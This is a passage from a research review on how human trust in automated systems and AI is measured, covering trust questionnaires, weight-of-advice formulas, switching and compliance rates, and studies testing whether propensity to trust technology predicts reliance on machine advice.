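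The survey also predicted whether people intended to use the application. The trust scores, together with age, gender, education, disposition and which version people had read, explained between 70% and 88% of the variance in intentions. Without the trust scores, the other factors explained between 32% and 64%.

These numbers probably overstate how well the survey predicts behaviour. People rated "I can trust the system" and, moments later, statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is nearly the same question. Nobody had to act on their answer or face the consequences of a mistake. In the health experiment, where people could switch to the AI's advice, trust was a much weaker predictor of what they did. McGrath and colleagues call for tests against actual behaviour.

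They also made a short form for measuring trust repeatedly during a task. On its three items, people rate how confident they feel in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they believe they can trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, half the participants filled in the short form and half the full survey. Ratings of good and bad assistants differed by 2.1 and 1.9 standard deviations on the short form, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 on the full survey.

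The short form had an alpha of 0.97, which for three items means an average correlation of about 0.92, so people were in effect answering one question three times. This matters little for tracking whether trust rises or falls. But because the short form has no distrust items, it can't show whether someone who trusts an assistant is also suspicious of it. It did detect the drop in trust when the assistant hid its sponsorship, even though none of its items mentions integrity.

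### Trusting a system and finding it trustworthy

"The system is reliable" is a claim about a machine, while "I can trust the system" describes a person's attitude towards it. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, people first judge how able, well-meaning and principled another party is. These judgements of trustworthiness lead to trust, and trust leads people to take risks. Someone may consider a self-driving car reliable and still be unwilling to take their hands off the wheel, because a rare failure could kill them.

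Many questionnaires mix trust with perceived trustworthiness. Of the sixteen types of self-report, Kohn and colleagues classed seven as measuring both, two as measuring only perceived trustworthiness, five as measuring only trust, and two as measuring disposition. Seven of the twelve statements in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey describe the system, and one of the other five is about familiarity. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) therefore describes the survey as measuring a judgement about the system's trustworthiness.

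Körber's questionnaire has a similar problem. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry, Körber defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of an automated system, but the reviewers judged that the items do not capture this. Some items are about the system's developers, and others, such as "Automated systems generally work well", are about machines in general. If a researcher averages all 19 items, the score will correlate with propensity to trust partly because some of the items measure that propensity.

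Experiments can also leave out part of what trust means. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of research methods, found that researchers do not fully include vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude in their studies. If participants have nothing to lose, they may report only how good the AI seems.

One defence of the questionnaires is that people's answers hardly distinguish between trusting a system and thinking it reliable. In the Army data, "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system" correlated at 0.88. Lee and See also define trust as an attitude, and attitudes rest partly on beliefs, so believing that a system is reliable is at least a large part of trusting it. But the correlation may be high only because little was at stake in the experiments. If researchers raised the stakes without changing the machine's performance, people should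 still call it reliable but be less willing to depend on it. A questionnaire whose scores stayed the same would be measuring perceived trustworthiness rather than trust.

### Asking about disposition and trust together

Many researchers measure propensity and trust in the same sitting, with similar statements and the same range of answers. This can make the scores correlate even if propensity and trust are unrelated. Some people use the ends of a scale more than others, tend to agree with statements, or happen to be in a good mood, and this affects their answers to both questionnaires. If such influences account for 20% of the variance in each of two questionnaires that otherwise have nothing in common, the scores will correlate at 0.2.

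McGrath and colleagues' four studies give an idea of how serious the problem is, because participants also answered questions about how readily they trust other people. Answering habits should affect those questions about as much as the questions about machines. The table gives the median correlations with trust in the AI across ten groups of about 90 people, two of which used the short form.

| Disposition | Good AI | Bad AI | Both together |
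|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Propensity to trust people | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Trust in the AI was more closely related to the propensity to trust machines than to the propensity to trust people, so general answering habits probably explain only a small part of the correlation. But the comparison can't rule out that respondents wanted to be consistent. Someone who has just agreed that they tend to trust machines may feel they ought to trust the next machine they read about, whereas a statement about trusting people wouldn't create that pressure.

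Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring propensity days or weeks before the experiment, or by recording what people do instead of asking for another rating. In the health experiment, propensity was much more closely related to trust ratings than to switching. This may be partly because propensity and trust were both measured by questionnaire, though trust and behaviour can also differ for other reasons.

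The table also shows that disposition mattered more when the AI was good. McGrath and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to a bad AI may depend more on whether they expect automation to be perfect. Disposition may also matter little when an AI has an obvious fault, since trusting and distrusting people can both see it.

### From "machines" to AI

Most propensity scales refer to "technology" or "machines", and many of their items date from before chatbots were common. The answers may therefore be only weakly related to trust in a system that writes, advises and sometimes makes things up. Trust in a conversational AI might even depend more on a person's readiness to trust people than to trust technology.

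The results in the table suggest the opposite. Answers about machines carried over to AI to some extent, but answers about people hardly did. However, the participants read short descriptions, most of which presented the AI as a tool for a single task. People who have talked to an assistant for months might draw more on how they judge other people.

Some of the wording in the Trust in Automated Systems Survey may suit AI better than the machines of its time. The words "deceptive" and "integrity" make sense for an assistant that hides its sponsorship but are hard to apply to a pump. To test the wording of propensity scales, researchers could give one group items about "machines" and another group the same items about "AI", then see some weeks later which scores better predict how people respond to an AI's advice.

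## How is the weight given to a machine's advice measured?

To test whether propensity scores predict behaviour, researchers need to measure how much a machine's advice changed each person's answer. If the answer is a number, they can work out how far it moved towards the advice. If the answer is yes or no, they count how often people switched. If the machine is an alarm, they count how often people acted on it.

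### The weight of advice

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 coins. A computer then estimates 60, and the person settles on 45. The formula for the weight of advice is:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a person first answers 40, receives advice of 60 and then answers 45, the weight given to the advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.25, because the person moved a quarter of the way to the advice. The final answer is therefore a weighted average in which the advice counts for 25% and the first answer for 75%.

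Researchers often compare the measured weight with 0.5. Averaging two independent guesses cancels out some of their errors, so people who get advice from a randomly chosen peer should generally move halfway towards the advice, as Logg, Minson and Moore explain in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). The best weight is higher if the advisor is more accurate than the person, as many machines are.

### Where the formula goes wrong

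The formula divides by the gap between the advice and the first answer, so it gives no value if they are equal and can give extreme values if they are nearly equal. People sometimes move away from the advice, which makes the weight negative, or past it, which makes the weight greater than 1. The table shows five invented rounds of the coin task and two common ways of limiting the values.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Weight | Cut off at 0 and 1 | Cut off at -1 and 1 |
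|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 64 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 60 | 36 | -0.2 | 0 | -0.2 |
| 59 | 60 | 57 | -2 | 0 | -1 |
| Average | | | -0.15 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

In the last round the person moved by only two coins, but this made the average weight negative. Like many researchers, Logg and colleagues replaced values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This stops one unusual round from dominating the average, but it also treats someone who moves away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

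Cutting values off can also bias the average. Suppose someone ignores the advice but randomly changes each answer by 5 coins up or down. If the gap is 20 coins, the weights are 0.25 and -0.25, which average 0. Setting the negative weight to 0 raises the average to 0.125, so the person seems to have taken some advice. A lower limit of -1 avoids this problem. But an upper limit of 1 lowers the average for people who adopt the advice and then waver around it, because it removes only their overshoots.

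Moving past the advice can be sensible. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, asked people to choose between two options, such as two periods of art, by setting a slider to show how sure they were. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a painting is Baroque, and an independent advisor is 70% sure. Two opinions support the same answer, so the person could reasonably become about 78% sure, which is a weight of 1.8. To capture such cases, Vodrahalli and colleagues allowed weights from -5 to 5.

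### Fitting one weight to many answers

Instead of averaging ratios, researchers can look for the single weight that best predicts all the final answers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses the weight that makes the squared prediction errors as small as possible. If "gap" means the advice minus the first answer, and "move" means the final answer minus the first answer, that weight is:

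weight = sum of (gap × move) / sum of (gap × gap)

This is the same as averaging the ratios with each weighted by the square of its gap. A round with a gap of 20 counts 400 times as much as a round with a gap of 1, so rounds with very small gaps hardly affect the result. For the five invented rounds in the table, the result is 498 / 1601, or 0.31. The same study also reports a simpler summary, which drops gaps of less than five units and cuts off the remaining ratios at 0 and 1. It also gives 0.31 for these rounds.

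Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2023), in *Novel Insights Into the Wisdom of Crowds by Process-Consistent Modeling*, take the regression further by letting the weight vary between people and tasks. Rebholz and colleagues published on the method again in 2024. It has two equations:

final answer = weight × advice + (1 − weight) × first answer + error

weight = overall average + person's deviation + task's deviation + effects of other factors

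A person's deviation shows how much more or less weight they give to advice than other people do, after allowing for tasks that make everybody more receptive. Researchers can also add a questionnaire score to the second equation to see whether it predicts the weight. Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024) did this in *Time for an Update*, using scientific evidence in place of advice. They asked 297 people to rate how likely each of 20 hypotheses was, before and after showing them invented study results. People who trusted psychological science more changed their beliefs more.

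Regression has a drawback if people respond differently to near and distant advice, because its result then mostly reflects the distant advice. There is some evidence that they do. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) describes an experiment in which people estimated the distances between European capitals and discounted advice that was very close to their own answer or very far from it. Kämmer (2023) describes a proposal by Dalal and Baines to replace the weight of advice with polynomial regression, which can represent curved relationships between the first answer, the advice and the final answer.

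### Whether to move, and how far

An average weight of 0.4 could mean that ten people each moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or that four adopted it completely and six ignored it. Himmelstein and Budescu found peaks at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between in the weights from three earlier studies. They therefore model advice taking in two stages, in which people first decline the advice, adopt it or decide to compromise, and those who compromise then decide how far to move.

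Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but responses varied a great deal between studies and between individuals. In some studies, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly separate the decision to use the advice, which they call "activation", from the decision about how far to move, which they call "integration". They showed everyone advice based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, but told some people that it came from a human and others that it came from an AI. They counted people as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width. The table shows how often this happened and which source people on average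 expected to do better.

| Task | Expected to do better | Activated by "AI" advice | Activated by "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art period of a painting | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| City in a photograph | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Sarcasm in an online post | Humans | 34.0% | 39.8% |
| Income level from census data | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |

People were more likely to change their answer when the advice came from the source they thought better at the task. When they did change it, how far they moved did not differ significantly between the two sources. Himmelstein and Budescu reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed data from Logg and colleagues. People were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice outright, but those who compromised didn't move further towards it.

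The propensity to trust technology might affect whether people consider a machine's advice at all. If so, its correlation with the average weight would understate this effect, because the average also reflects how far people move towards the advice.

### Switching on yes-or-no questions

On a yes-or-no question, nobody can move part of the way. Researchers instead look at the cases where the person's first answer differed from the machine's:

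switching rate = number of switches to the machine's answer / number of first answers that differed from it

Suppose Gail and Hugh each answer 100 questions. Gail's first answer matches the machine's on 70 of them, and she switches to the machine's answer on 9 of the other 30. Hugh's first answer matches on 50, and he switches on 29 of the other 50. If neither abandons an answer that already matched, both end up agreeing with the machine on 79 questions. But Gail's switching rate is 30% and Hugh's is 58%, so the machine influenced Hugh much more.

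Some people would have changed their minds on a second look even without advice. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking a control group to answer twice with no advice. A person's switching rate is also imprecise if it is based on only a few disagreements. In the health experiment, each person judged a single case, so researchers could observe only whether that person switched on that occasion.

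The switching rate also doesn't measure changes in confidence. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the answer is yes, learns that a machine puts the chance of yes at 20%, and ends up 55% sure that it is yes. This person hasn't switched answers, but their confidence has moved halfway to the machine's estimate.

### Responding to alarms and to silence

Researchers in human factors often study machines that either give a warning or stay silent. In this research, "compliance" means acting on a warning, and "reliance" means taking silence as a sign that all is well. "Reliance" has a broader meaning elsewhere in this report. People can do one without the other. After many false alarms, for example, a crew may stop acting on warnings but still feel safe when the alarm is silent.

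Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, measured both. Thirty certified airport screeners and 30 students looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Half of each group could use an aid that flagged suspicious bags and displayed "No target" for the others. The researchers calculated:

compliance = flagged bags that the person judged not OK / all flagged bags

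reliance = unflagged bags that the person judged OK / all unflagged bags

Compliance was 76% and reliance 96% among the experts, compared with 58% and 88% among the novices. The aid never missed a weapon, and about 75% of its warnings were correct. Because the experts' figures were close to the aid's actual accuracy, Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experts were better able to judge how reliable it was.

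A simpler possible explanation is that the differences between the groups reflect the experts' skill at spotting weapons more than their response to the aid. Participants did not give an answer before seeing the aid's verdict, so compliance includes cases where they would have stopped the bag anyway. The average scores of people who worked without the aid imply that experts stopped about 76% of bags with weapons and 6% of harmless bags, while novices stopped about 48% and 11%. If three quarters of flagged bags contained weapons, experts who ignored the aid would still have "complied" with about 59% of its warnings, and novices with about 39%. Their "reliance" would have been about 94% and 89%. The aid significantly improved detection only among the novices, which also fits this explanation.

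The measures also leave out the people who used the aid least. Three of the 15 experts who could have used it chose to work without any support, so the researchers excluded them when calculating compliance and reliance. Anyone relating these measures to propensity would need to report such people separately, because refusing a machine's help altogether is the clearest form of disuse.

### How far people usually move

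*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 effects from 129 independent datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice, though tests for publication bias suggest that the true figure may be lower.

People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description of the advisor suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These figures mainly reflect what researchers told people about the advisor, so they don't show that people can recognise good advice. They are also not specific to machines, because the analysis covered advice from people as well as from algorithms.

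When the description was neutral, people gave advice more weight on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with a definite answer. The difference between an average weight of 0.4 in one experiment and 0.3 in another might therefore be due to the tasks or the descriptions, even if the participants were equally ready to take advice.

### The same advice from a person or an algorithm

To isolate the effect of the source, Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and varied only its description. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, based on earlier participants' guesses. Some read that this was the average of those guesses, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from them. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when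 the estimate was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people.

Logg and colleagues call this preference "algorithm appreciation". They found it again when people predicted the chart positions of songs (a weight of 0.37 for the algorithm's advice and 0.21 for other people's) and how attractive someone would find a potential date (0.38 and 0.26). When they asked 119 other researchers to predict the results of the dating experiment, those researchers on average expected people to give the algorithm less weight than human advice.

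*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021) reports a similar result, with a weight about 0.11 higher for advice from an algorithm than from a crowd, and a larger difference on harder problems. The preference isn't universal, though. On the sarcasm task, people responded more often to human advice. In a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion changed their answers about equally often whichever source they were told the advice came from. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also found no significant differences between the weights people gave to two kinds of AI and a human expert.

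### After people see an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found the opposite pattern once people had seen an algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using information from the students' applications. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how accurate each one was. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

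People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat their own predictions. This happened in all four studies that varied whether people saw the model's results, including two on airline passenger numbers in which human predictions had nearly twice the model's error. It also happened when people chose between the model and another participant. People were not significantly less likely to choose a human forecaster after seeing that forecaster's mistakes.

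People who had seen neither forecaster's results chose the model more often than the human. The findings therefore do not show that people reject algorithms in general, although Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers have often cited them that way. The outcome was also an all-or-nothing choice, whereas the weight of advice allows for compromise. Someone who would move 40% of the way towards each of the model's predictions might still pick their own if forced to choose, and would then be counted the same as someone who ignored the model.

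Seeing an algorithm make mistakes does not always make people reluctant to use its advice. In *Algorithm aversion?* (2022), 389 people forecast demand for a product and received feedback on their own accuracy and the advisor's after each round. When the advice was about as accurate as people's own first forecasts, they gave it more weight if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a colleague, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.

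### Averages and individuals

Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion are differences between group averages, so they don't show which people rely on machines more than others. If describing the advisor as an algorithm raised the weight everyone gave its advice by 0.15, people's order from least to most receptive would stay the same. Propensity scores could correlate strongly with the weight of advice, or not at all, and the average shift would be the same.

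In the photograph experiment, people who received the same description of the advice's source differed widely in the weight they gave it. The standard deviation of the weights was 0.37 for advice described as coming from an algorithm and 0.35 for advice described as coming from people, more than twice the difference between the two averages. The description accounted for only about 4% of the variance in weights. Lasting differences between people accounted for at most part of the rest. Each person made only one judgement, so a high weight might reflect a general readiness to take advice or an unsure first guess. Researchers can separate the two only by giving each person several pieces of advice.

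Bailey and colleagues found that age and gender did not predict the weight of advice, but this finding has a similar limitation. They compared samples by average age and share of women, which can easily miss differences between individuals within a sample.

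## Do people who score higher give more weight to a machine's advice?

Few studies have tested this directly by comparing people's scores on a propensity questionnaire with what they do with a machine's advice. In the best test so far, high scorers followed the advice hardly more often than low scorers. Of two smaller experiments, one found a link and the other didn't. Many more studies are related, but they measure trust in a particular system, or personality, or only what people say they would do.

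### Switching after AI health advice

Kopka and colleagues picked each participant's case at random from 27 descriptions of real patients. Only the 146 participants whose first choice differed from the AI's advice could switch to it. After their second choice, participants filled in a new ten-item scale on their trust in and distrust of this advice, as well as the Trust in Automated Systems Survey and a scale of propensity to trust technology.

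| Questionnaire | Correlation with switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in this advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Distrust of this advice | -0.19 | -0.34 to -0.02 |
| Trust in Automated Systems Survey | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | -0.10 to 0.23 |

If half of the people switched, and a questionnaire only divided people into an upper and a lower half, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that 67.5% of the upper half and 32.5% of the lower half switched. With a correlation of 0.07, the figures would be 53.5% and 46.5%.

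The trust scale has an advantage over the others because items such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice" nearly describe what a person who switched has just done. The gap between 0.35 and 0.07 is very unlikely to be chance, if the questionnaires correlated with each other among these 146 people as they did in the whole sample. The gap between 0.35 and 0.24 could be chance, so it is less certain that the new scale predicts switching better than the older survey, which is one of the advantages Kopka and colleagues see in it.

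Researchers often suppose that propensity affects behaviour through trust in the system, and *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, was based on the same hypothesis. Propensity correlated at 0.53 with trust in the health advice. If it affected switching only through that trust, its correlation with switching should be about 0.19, which the interval does not exclude.

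The experiment was also rather small for detecting a weak correlation. With 146 people, a true correlation of 0.19 would be statistically significant only about 63% of the time. To raise this to 80%, researchers would need about 215 people who disagreed with the AI, or about 1,600 if the true correlation were 0.07. The results make a correlation above 0.23 unlikely, and even a correlation of 0.23 would account for only 5% of the variance.

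There is no sign that propensity matters beyond its connection to trust in the advice. Among people who trusted the advice equally, those with higher propensity scores were if anything slightly less likely to switch, but the correlation of about -0.15 could be due to chance.

However, these figures come from one decision per person, which is a poor guide to how readily someone follows machines in general. Suppose people's chances of switching average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If propensity correlated at 0.5 with those chances, it would correlate at only 0.20 with a single decision, but at nearly 0.45 with how often each person switched over 20 decisions. Propensity could therefore have a modest influence over many decisions that Kopka and colleagues were unlikely to detect from one.

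The order of the questionnaires probably didn't hide a link between trust and switching. Participants described their general readiness to trust technology just after dealing with an AI, and following its advice may have made some of them more favourable towards technology. This would raise the correlation with switching.

### Betting on a robot

Jessup and colleagues did find a link. In their experiment, 55 people answered questions about their propensity to trust "technology" and an "automated agent", then played a betting game with a robot partner. The researchers used the size of the bets as a measure of trusting behaviour, because players who stake more depend more on their partner.

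Only the "automated agent" wording significantly predicted both how trustworthy people found the robot and how they bet. This fits a general finding in attitude research that a questionnaire predicts behaviour better if its questions are about the same thing the behaviour involves.

The sample is too small to show how strong the link is. With 55 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.19, as one might expect from the health experiment, a study of this size would detect it less than a third of the time, and would overstate it whenever it did. It is also unclear whether the reworded scale is the better predictor of bets. If the correlations were 0.30 for one wording and 0.20 for the other, only the first would be significant, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

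Betting on a robot also differs from taking its advice. The players didn't give their own answers first, so their bets can't measure how much the robot changed their minds.

### Pilots who could switch on automation

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave Jessup's reworded scale to 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators then did four computer trials of about five minutes each, in which they had to track a target, manage resources, monitor a system and handle communications all at once. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, which was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two. If they did badly on a task, a prompt to use the automation appeared on the screen.

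The researchers recorded how long the automation was on, whether the aviators switched it on without a prompt, and whether they switched it on after one. Switching it on after a prompt is the closest of these measures to taking advice.

Aviators with higher propensity scores gave the automation higher ratings on the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, which they filled in after each trial. But neither propensity nor the trust ratings significantly predicted any of the three measures of use. The p-values for propensity were 0.74 for switching the automation on unprompted, 0.72 for responding to a prompt, and above 0.48 for how long it stayed on.

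A sample of 17 people is too small to establish the gap between belief and behaviour that Ranes and colleagues describe. With that sample, even a correlation of zero between propensity and use would have a 95% interval from about -0.48 to 0.48, which includes all four correlations with switching in the health experiment. The four trials per person don't help much, because each aviator has only one propensity score. The evidence for a link between propensity and trust ratings is also weak (p = 0.047).

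The task made much more difference to the aviators' use of automation. They switched it on unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources, but in only 24 of 68 for monitoring the system. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% accurate made no significant difference to how much they used it, so a small influence of disposition was unlikely to show up in such short trials.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025), which examines how people's trust in an AI affects their next decision, cites two earlier studies in which propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI. These results add to the impression that any link is weak, but they are good evidence of that only if the studies were large enough to detect a stronger one.

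### When a person and a machine disagree

Trust in machines might show most clearly when a machine and a human give conflicting advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* (Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, 2015), participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person.

Participants often disregarded both advisors. Among those who used the advice, people who liked the automation better than the human advisor shifted towards the automation during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trusting one advisor more than the other significantly predicted whose advice people followed.

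Merritt and colleagues compared people's attitudes to these two particular advisors, so this is not a test of propensity, the general readiness to trust machines. Propensity might not predict such a choice well anyway, because people who trust machines also tend to trust other people. Someone with a high propensity score may therefore think well of both advisors and have no strong preference between them.

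Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016) report results consistent with this in *In Automation We Trust?*. They asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of past bombings and enemy areas implicitly favoured one route, while an intelligence officer recommended another in a short video. Beforehand, the students had filled in a questionnaire on their general trust in people, with items such as "I believe in human goodness".

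Students who were more trusting in general gave higher trust ratings to both the officer and the map. With the other predictors held constant, students who scored one standard deviation higher on general trust rated the officer 0.50 standard deviations higher on average, and the map 0.33 higher. The students also chose a route, which would have shown whose advice they preferred, but Pearson and colleagues analysed only the ratings. They suggested that later studies measure trust and reliance together.

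### Trust in the system at hand

If propensity works through trust in the system, it matters how well that trust predicts behaviour outside the health experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), between 38% and 44% of participants, depending on the version of the AI, went from approving an expert's opinion to rejecting it after a conversation with the AI. People who thought the AI more competent were more likely to change their decision (standardised coefficient 0.21, controlling for their initial view). The other kinds of trust measured had no significant effect.

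*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a stronger link, but the figure can be misleading. Participants checked facts with help from an AI, and those who trusted it more agreed with its advice more often, with an overall correlation of 0.43. But the correlation was negative within each of the three groups compared. It was -0.35 in the group that saw no explanation, and -0.35 and -0.17 in the two groups that saw different kinds of explanation.

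If all these numbers are right, the positive overall figure comes from differences between the groups. People must have trusted some versions of the AI more and also agreed with them more, while within each group the more trusting people agreed slightly less. A propensity score could hardly predict that kind of agreement, because it describes differences between people, not between versions of a system. People who trusted the AI less also made more use of the underlying evidence, with a correlation of -0.29.

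In *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, Sharan and Romano (2020) had people play a card game in which they saw four cards numbered from 0 to 9 and guessed whether a face-down fifth card was higher or lower than the fourth. Over ten rounds, 113 of the players received suggestions, which they believed came from either earlier participants or an AI. The researchers had actually generated the suggestions at random. Afterwards, the players rated how much they had trusted the suggestions, and these ratings correlated at 0.22 with the number of times their guesses had matched the suggestions.

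But the players may hardly have followed the suggestions. Someone who ignored ten random suggestions would match about five of them by chance, and the average player matched 4.8. The number of matches also varied no more between players than expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.36 compared with an expected 1.58. So there was very little advice-following for trust to predict. Players who happened to agree with more of the suggestions might have rated them more highly afterwards.

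The results for the AI's suggestions are also hard to reconcile with a positive link. When Sharan and Romano divided these players by how much they trusted the suggestions, the more trusting half matched 4.6 suggestions on average and the less trusting half matched 5.4. They took this as support for a link between trust and behaviour, although the more trusting half matched fewer suggestions.

### Personality instead of propensity

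Some researchers measure personality to identify the people who follow machines. Hass gave 244 students 100 photographs of skin. For each one, they could either judge for themselves whether it showed cancer or leave the decision to an automated aid. The aid was right on 60% of the pictures, about as often as untrained people, so neither choice was obviously better. The students saw the correct answer after every picture and believed that a gift card of up to $8 depended on how well they did.

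Hass measured the students' traits, such as willingness to take risks, desire for control and belief in their own abilities. These traits predicted how much the students said they trusted automation, but not how often they used it. This result is stronger evidence than the one from the aviators. A study of 244 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18, and 100 decisions per person give a much more reliable measure of behaviour than a single decision. But the students had to choose before seeing the aid's answer, so Hass measured their readiness to delegate rather than the weight they gave to advice.

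Waggoner and Kennedy (2022) measured the weight of advice in *The Role of Personality in Trust in Public Policy Automation*. They recruited 395 people online and showed them eight profiles of real defendants in Florida. Participants estimated each defendant's chance of committing another crime within two years. They then saw an estimate attributed to a judge, an algorithm or a group of people like themselves, and could revise their own. The average weight was 0.29 for the algorithm, 0.23 for the judge and 0.16 for the group, although the advice was the same for all three.

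Each extra point on a five-point scale of need for cognition, meaning how much people enjoy thinking hard, raised the weight they gave the algorithm's advice by about 0.05 and lowered the weight they gave the group's advice by about the same amount. The formula for these weights may blur the results somewhat, because it counts someone who moved away from the advice as having moved towards it.

This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a stable trait affects the weight people give to an algorithm, but need for cognition is a different trait from propensity to trust technology. Waggoner and Kennedy also measured something much closer to propensity, by asking the same people eight questions about algorithms, including whether they would trust one over their own judgement when unsure. People with a higher need for cognition scored higher on these questions too. But Waggoner and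 Kennedy used the answers only as an outcome that personality might explain, and did not test whether the answers predicted how much weight people gave to advice. Such a test would be far more informative than the ones by Jessup and by Ranes, because it would use several judgements from each of nearly 400 people.

Sharan and Romano measured locus of control, the extent to which people believe that their own actions, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. Players who believed more in their own control matched fewer suggestions, with a correlation of -0.17. Sharan and Romano treat this as a real effect, but its p-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold for significance, and the doubts about whether anyone followed the suggestions apply here too. None of the five broad personality traits they measured correlated significantly with following the suggestions.

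### Saying that one would defer to a machine

Questionnaire scores look somewhat more useful when researchers ask people what they would do. For *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people, starting with computer science students in Milan. They took five items on trust in automation from Körber's questionnaire and added questions about imagined situations, such as whether respondents would follow a navigation system or a friend if the two disagreed, and whether they would want a judge or an AI to try them for a crime they had not committed.

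Trust in automation correlated at 0.16 with following the navigation system, 0.18 with preferring an AI in the trial, and 0.26 with being willing to see AI replace human experts. All the significant correlations lay between 0.15 and 0.26, two to four times the correlation of 0.07 between propensity and switching in the health experiment. Most of them still fall within the interval around that 0.07, so the difference may be partly chance.

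Correlations are also likely to be higher in a survey like this. The respondents answered all the questions in one sitting, so their answering habits and a wish to be consistent could raise the correlations. The questions are also nearly as general as the trust items, so someone who has just said that automated systems generally work well will draw on the same opinion when asked whether algorithms should replace experts. By contrast, a participant deciding what a patient should do has other things to consider, such as how serious the symptoms look and whether the advice makes sense.

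People also risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would use a machine. In a preliminary study, Hass asked people who had just sorted skin images without help whether they would have used automation if they could, and 84% said yes. When so many people give the same answer, it does little to identify those who will actually hand over a decision.

With 610 people in the survey, a correlation of only 0.08 is significant, but a large sample does not make correlations stronger, so it does not explain the higher correlations. Milella and Cabitza thought the differences between more and less trusting respondents were too small to matter much in practice. The correlations are still lower than the 0.35 between trust in the AI's health advice and switching, perhaps because the trust items did not refer to the particular machine that people then had to imagine using.

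### The results side by side

Only the first three rows of the table compare a propensity score with behaviour. The next six concern trust in, or liking for, a particular system, the following three concern personality, and the last concerns stated willingness. The table leaves out Pearson and colleagues, who did not analyse behaviour.

| Study | What the questionnaire measured | What people did | Result |
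|---|---|---|---|
| Kopka and colleagues, 146 people | Propensity to trust technology | Switched to the AI's health advice | r = 0.07 (-0.10 to 0.23) |
| Jessup and colleagues, 55 people | Propensity, "automated agent" wording | Bet on a robot partner | Significant link |
| Ranes and colleagues, 17 people | Propensity, Jessup's reworded scale | Used automation in a flight-related task | No significant link |
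| Kopka and colleagues, 146 people | Trust in the advice | Switched to the AI's health advice | r = 0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) |
| Kopka and colleagues, 146 people | Trust in Automated Systems Survey | Switched to the AI's health advice | r = 0.24 (0.09 to 0.39) |
| *Personalized to Persuade* | Trust in the AI's competence | Changed a decision after talking to the AI | Standardised coefficient 0.21 |
| *Show me the evidence* | Trust in the AI | Agreed with its advice on facts | r = 0.43 overall, -0.17 to -0.35 within groups |
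| Sharan and Romano, 113 people | Trust in the suggestions | Matched suggestions in a card game | r = 0.22 (0.04 to 0.39) |
| Merritt and colleagues | Liking and trust for the automation compared with the human | Followed one advisor more than the other | Liking mattered in the first half; neither did in the second |
| Hass, 244 people | Personality and similar traits | Left skin diagnoses to automation | No significant link |
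| Waggoner and Kennedy, 395 people | Need for cognition | Moved towards an algorithm's estimate | Weight of advice about 0.05 higher per point |
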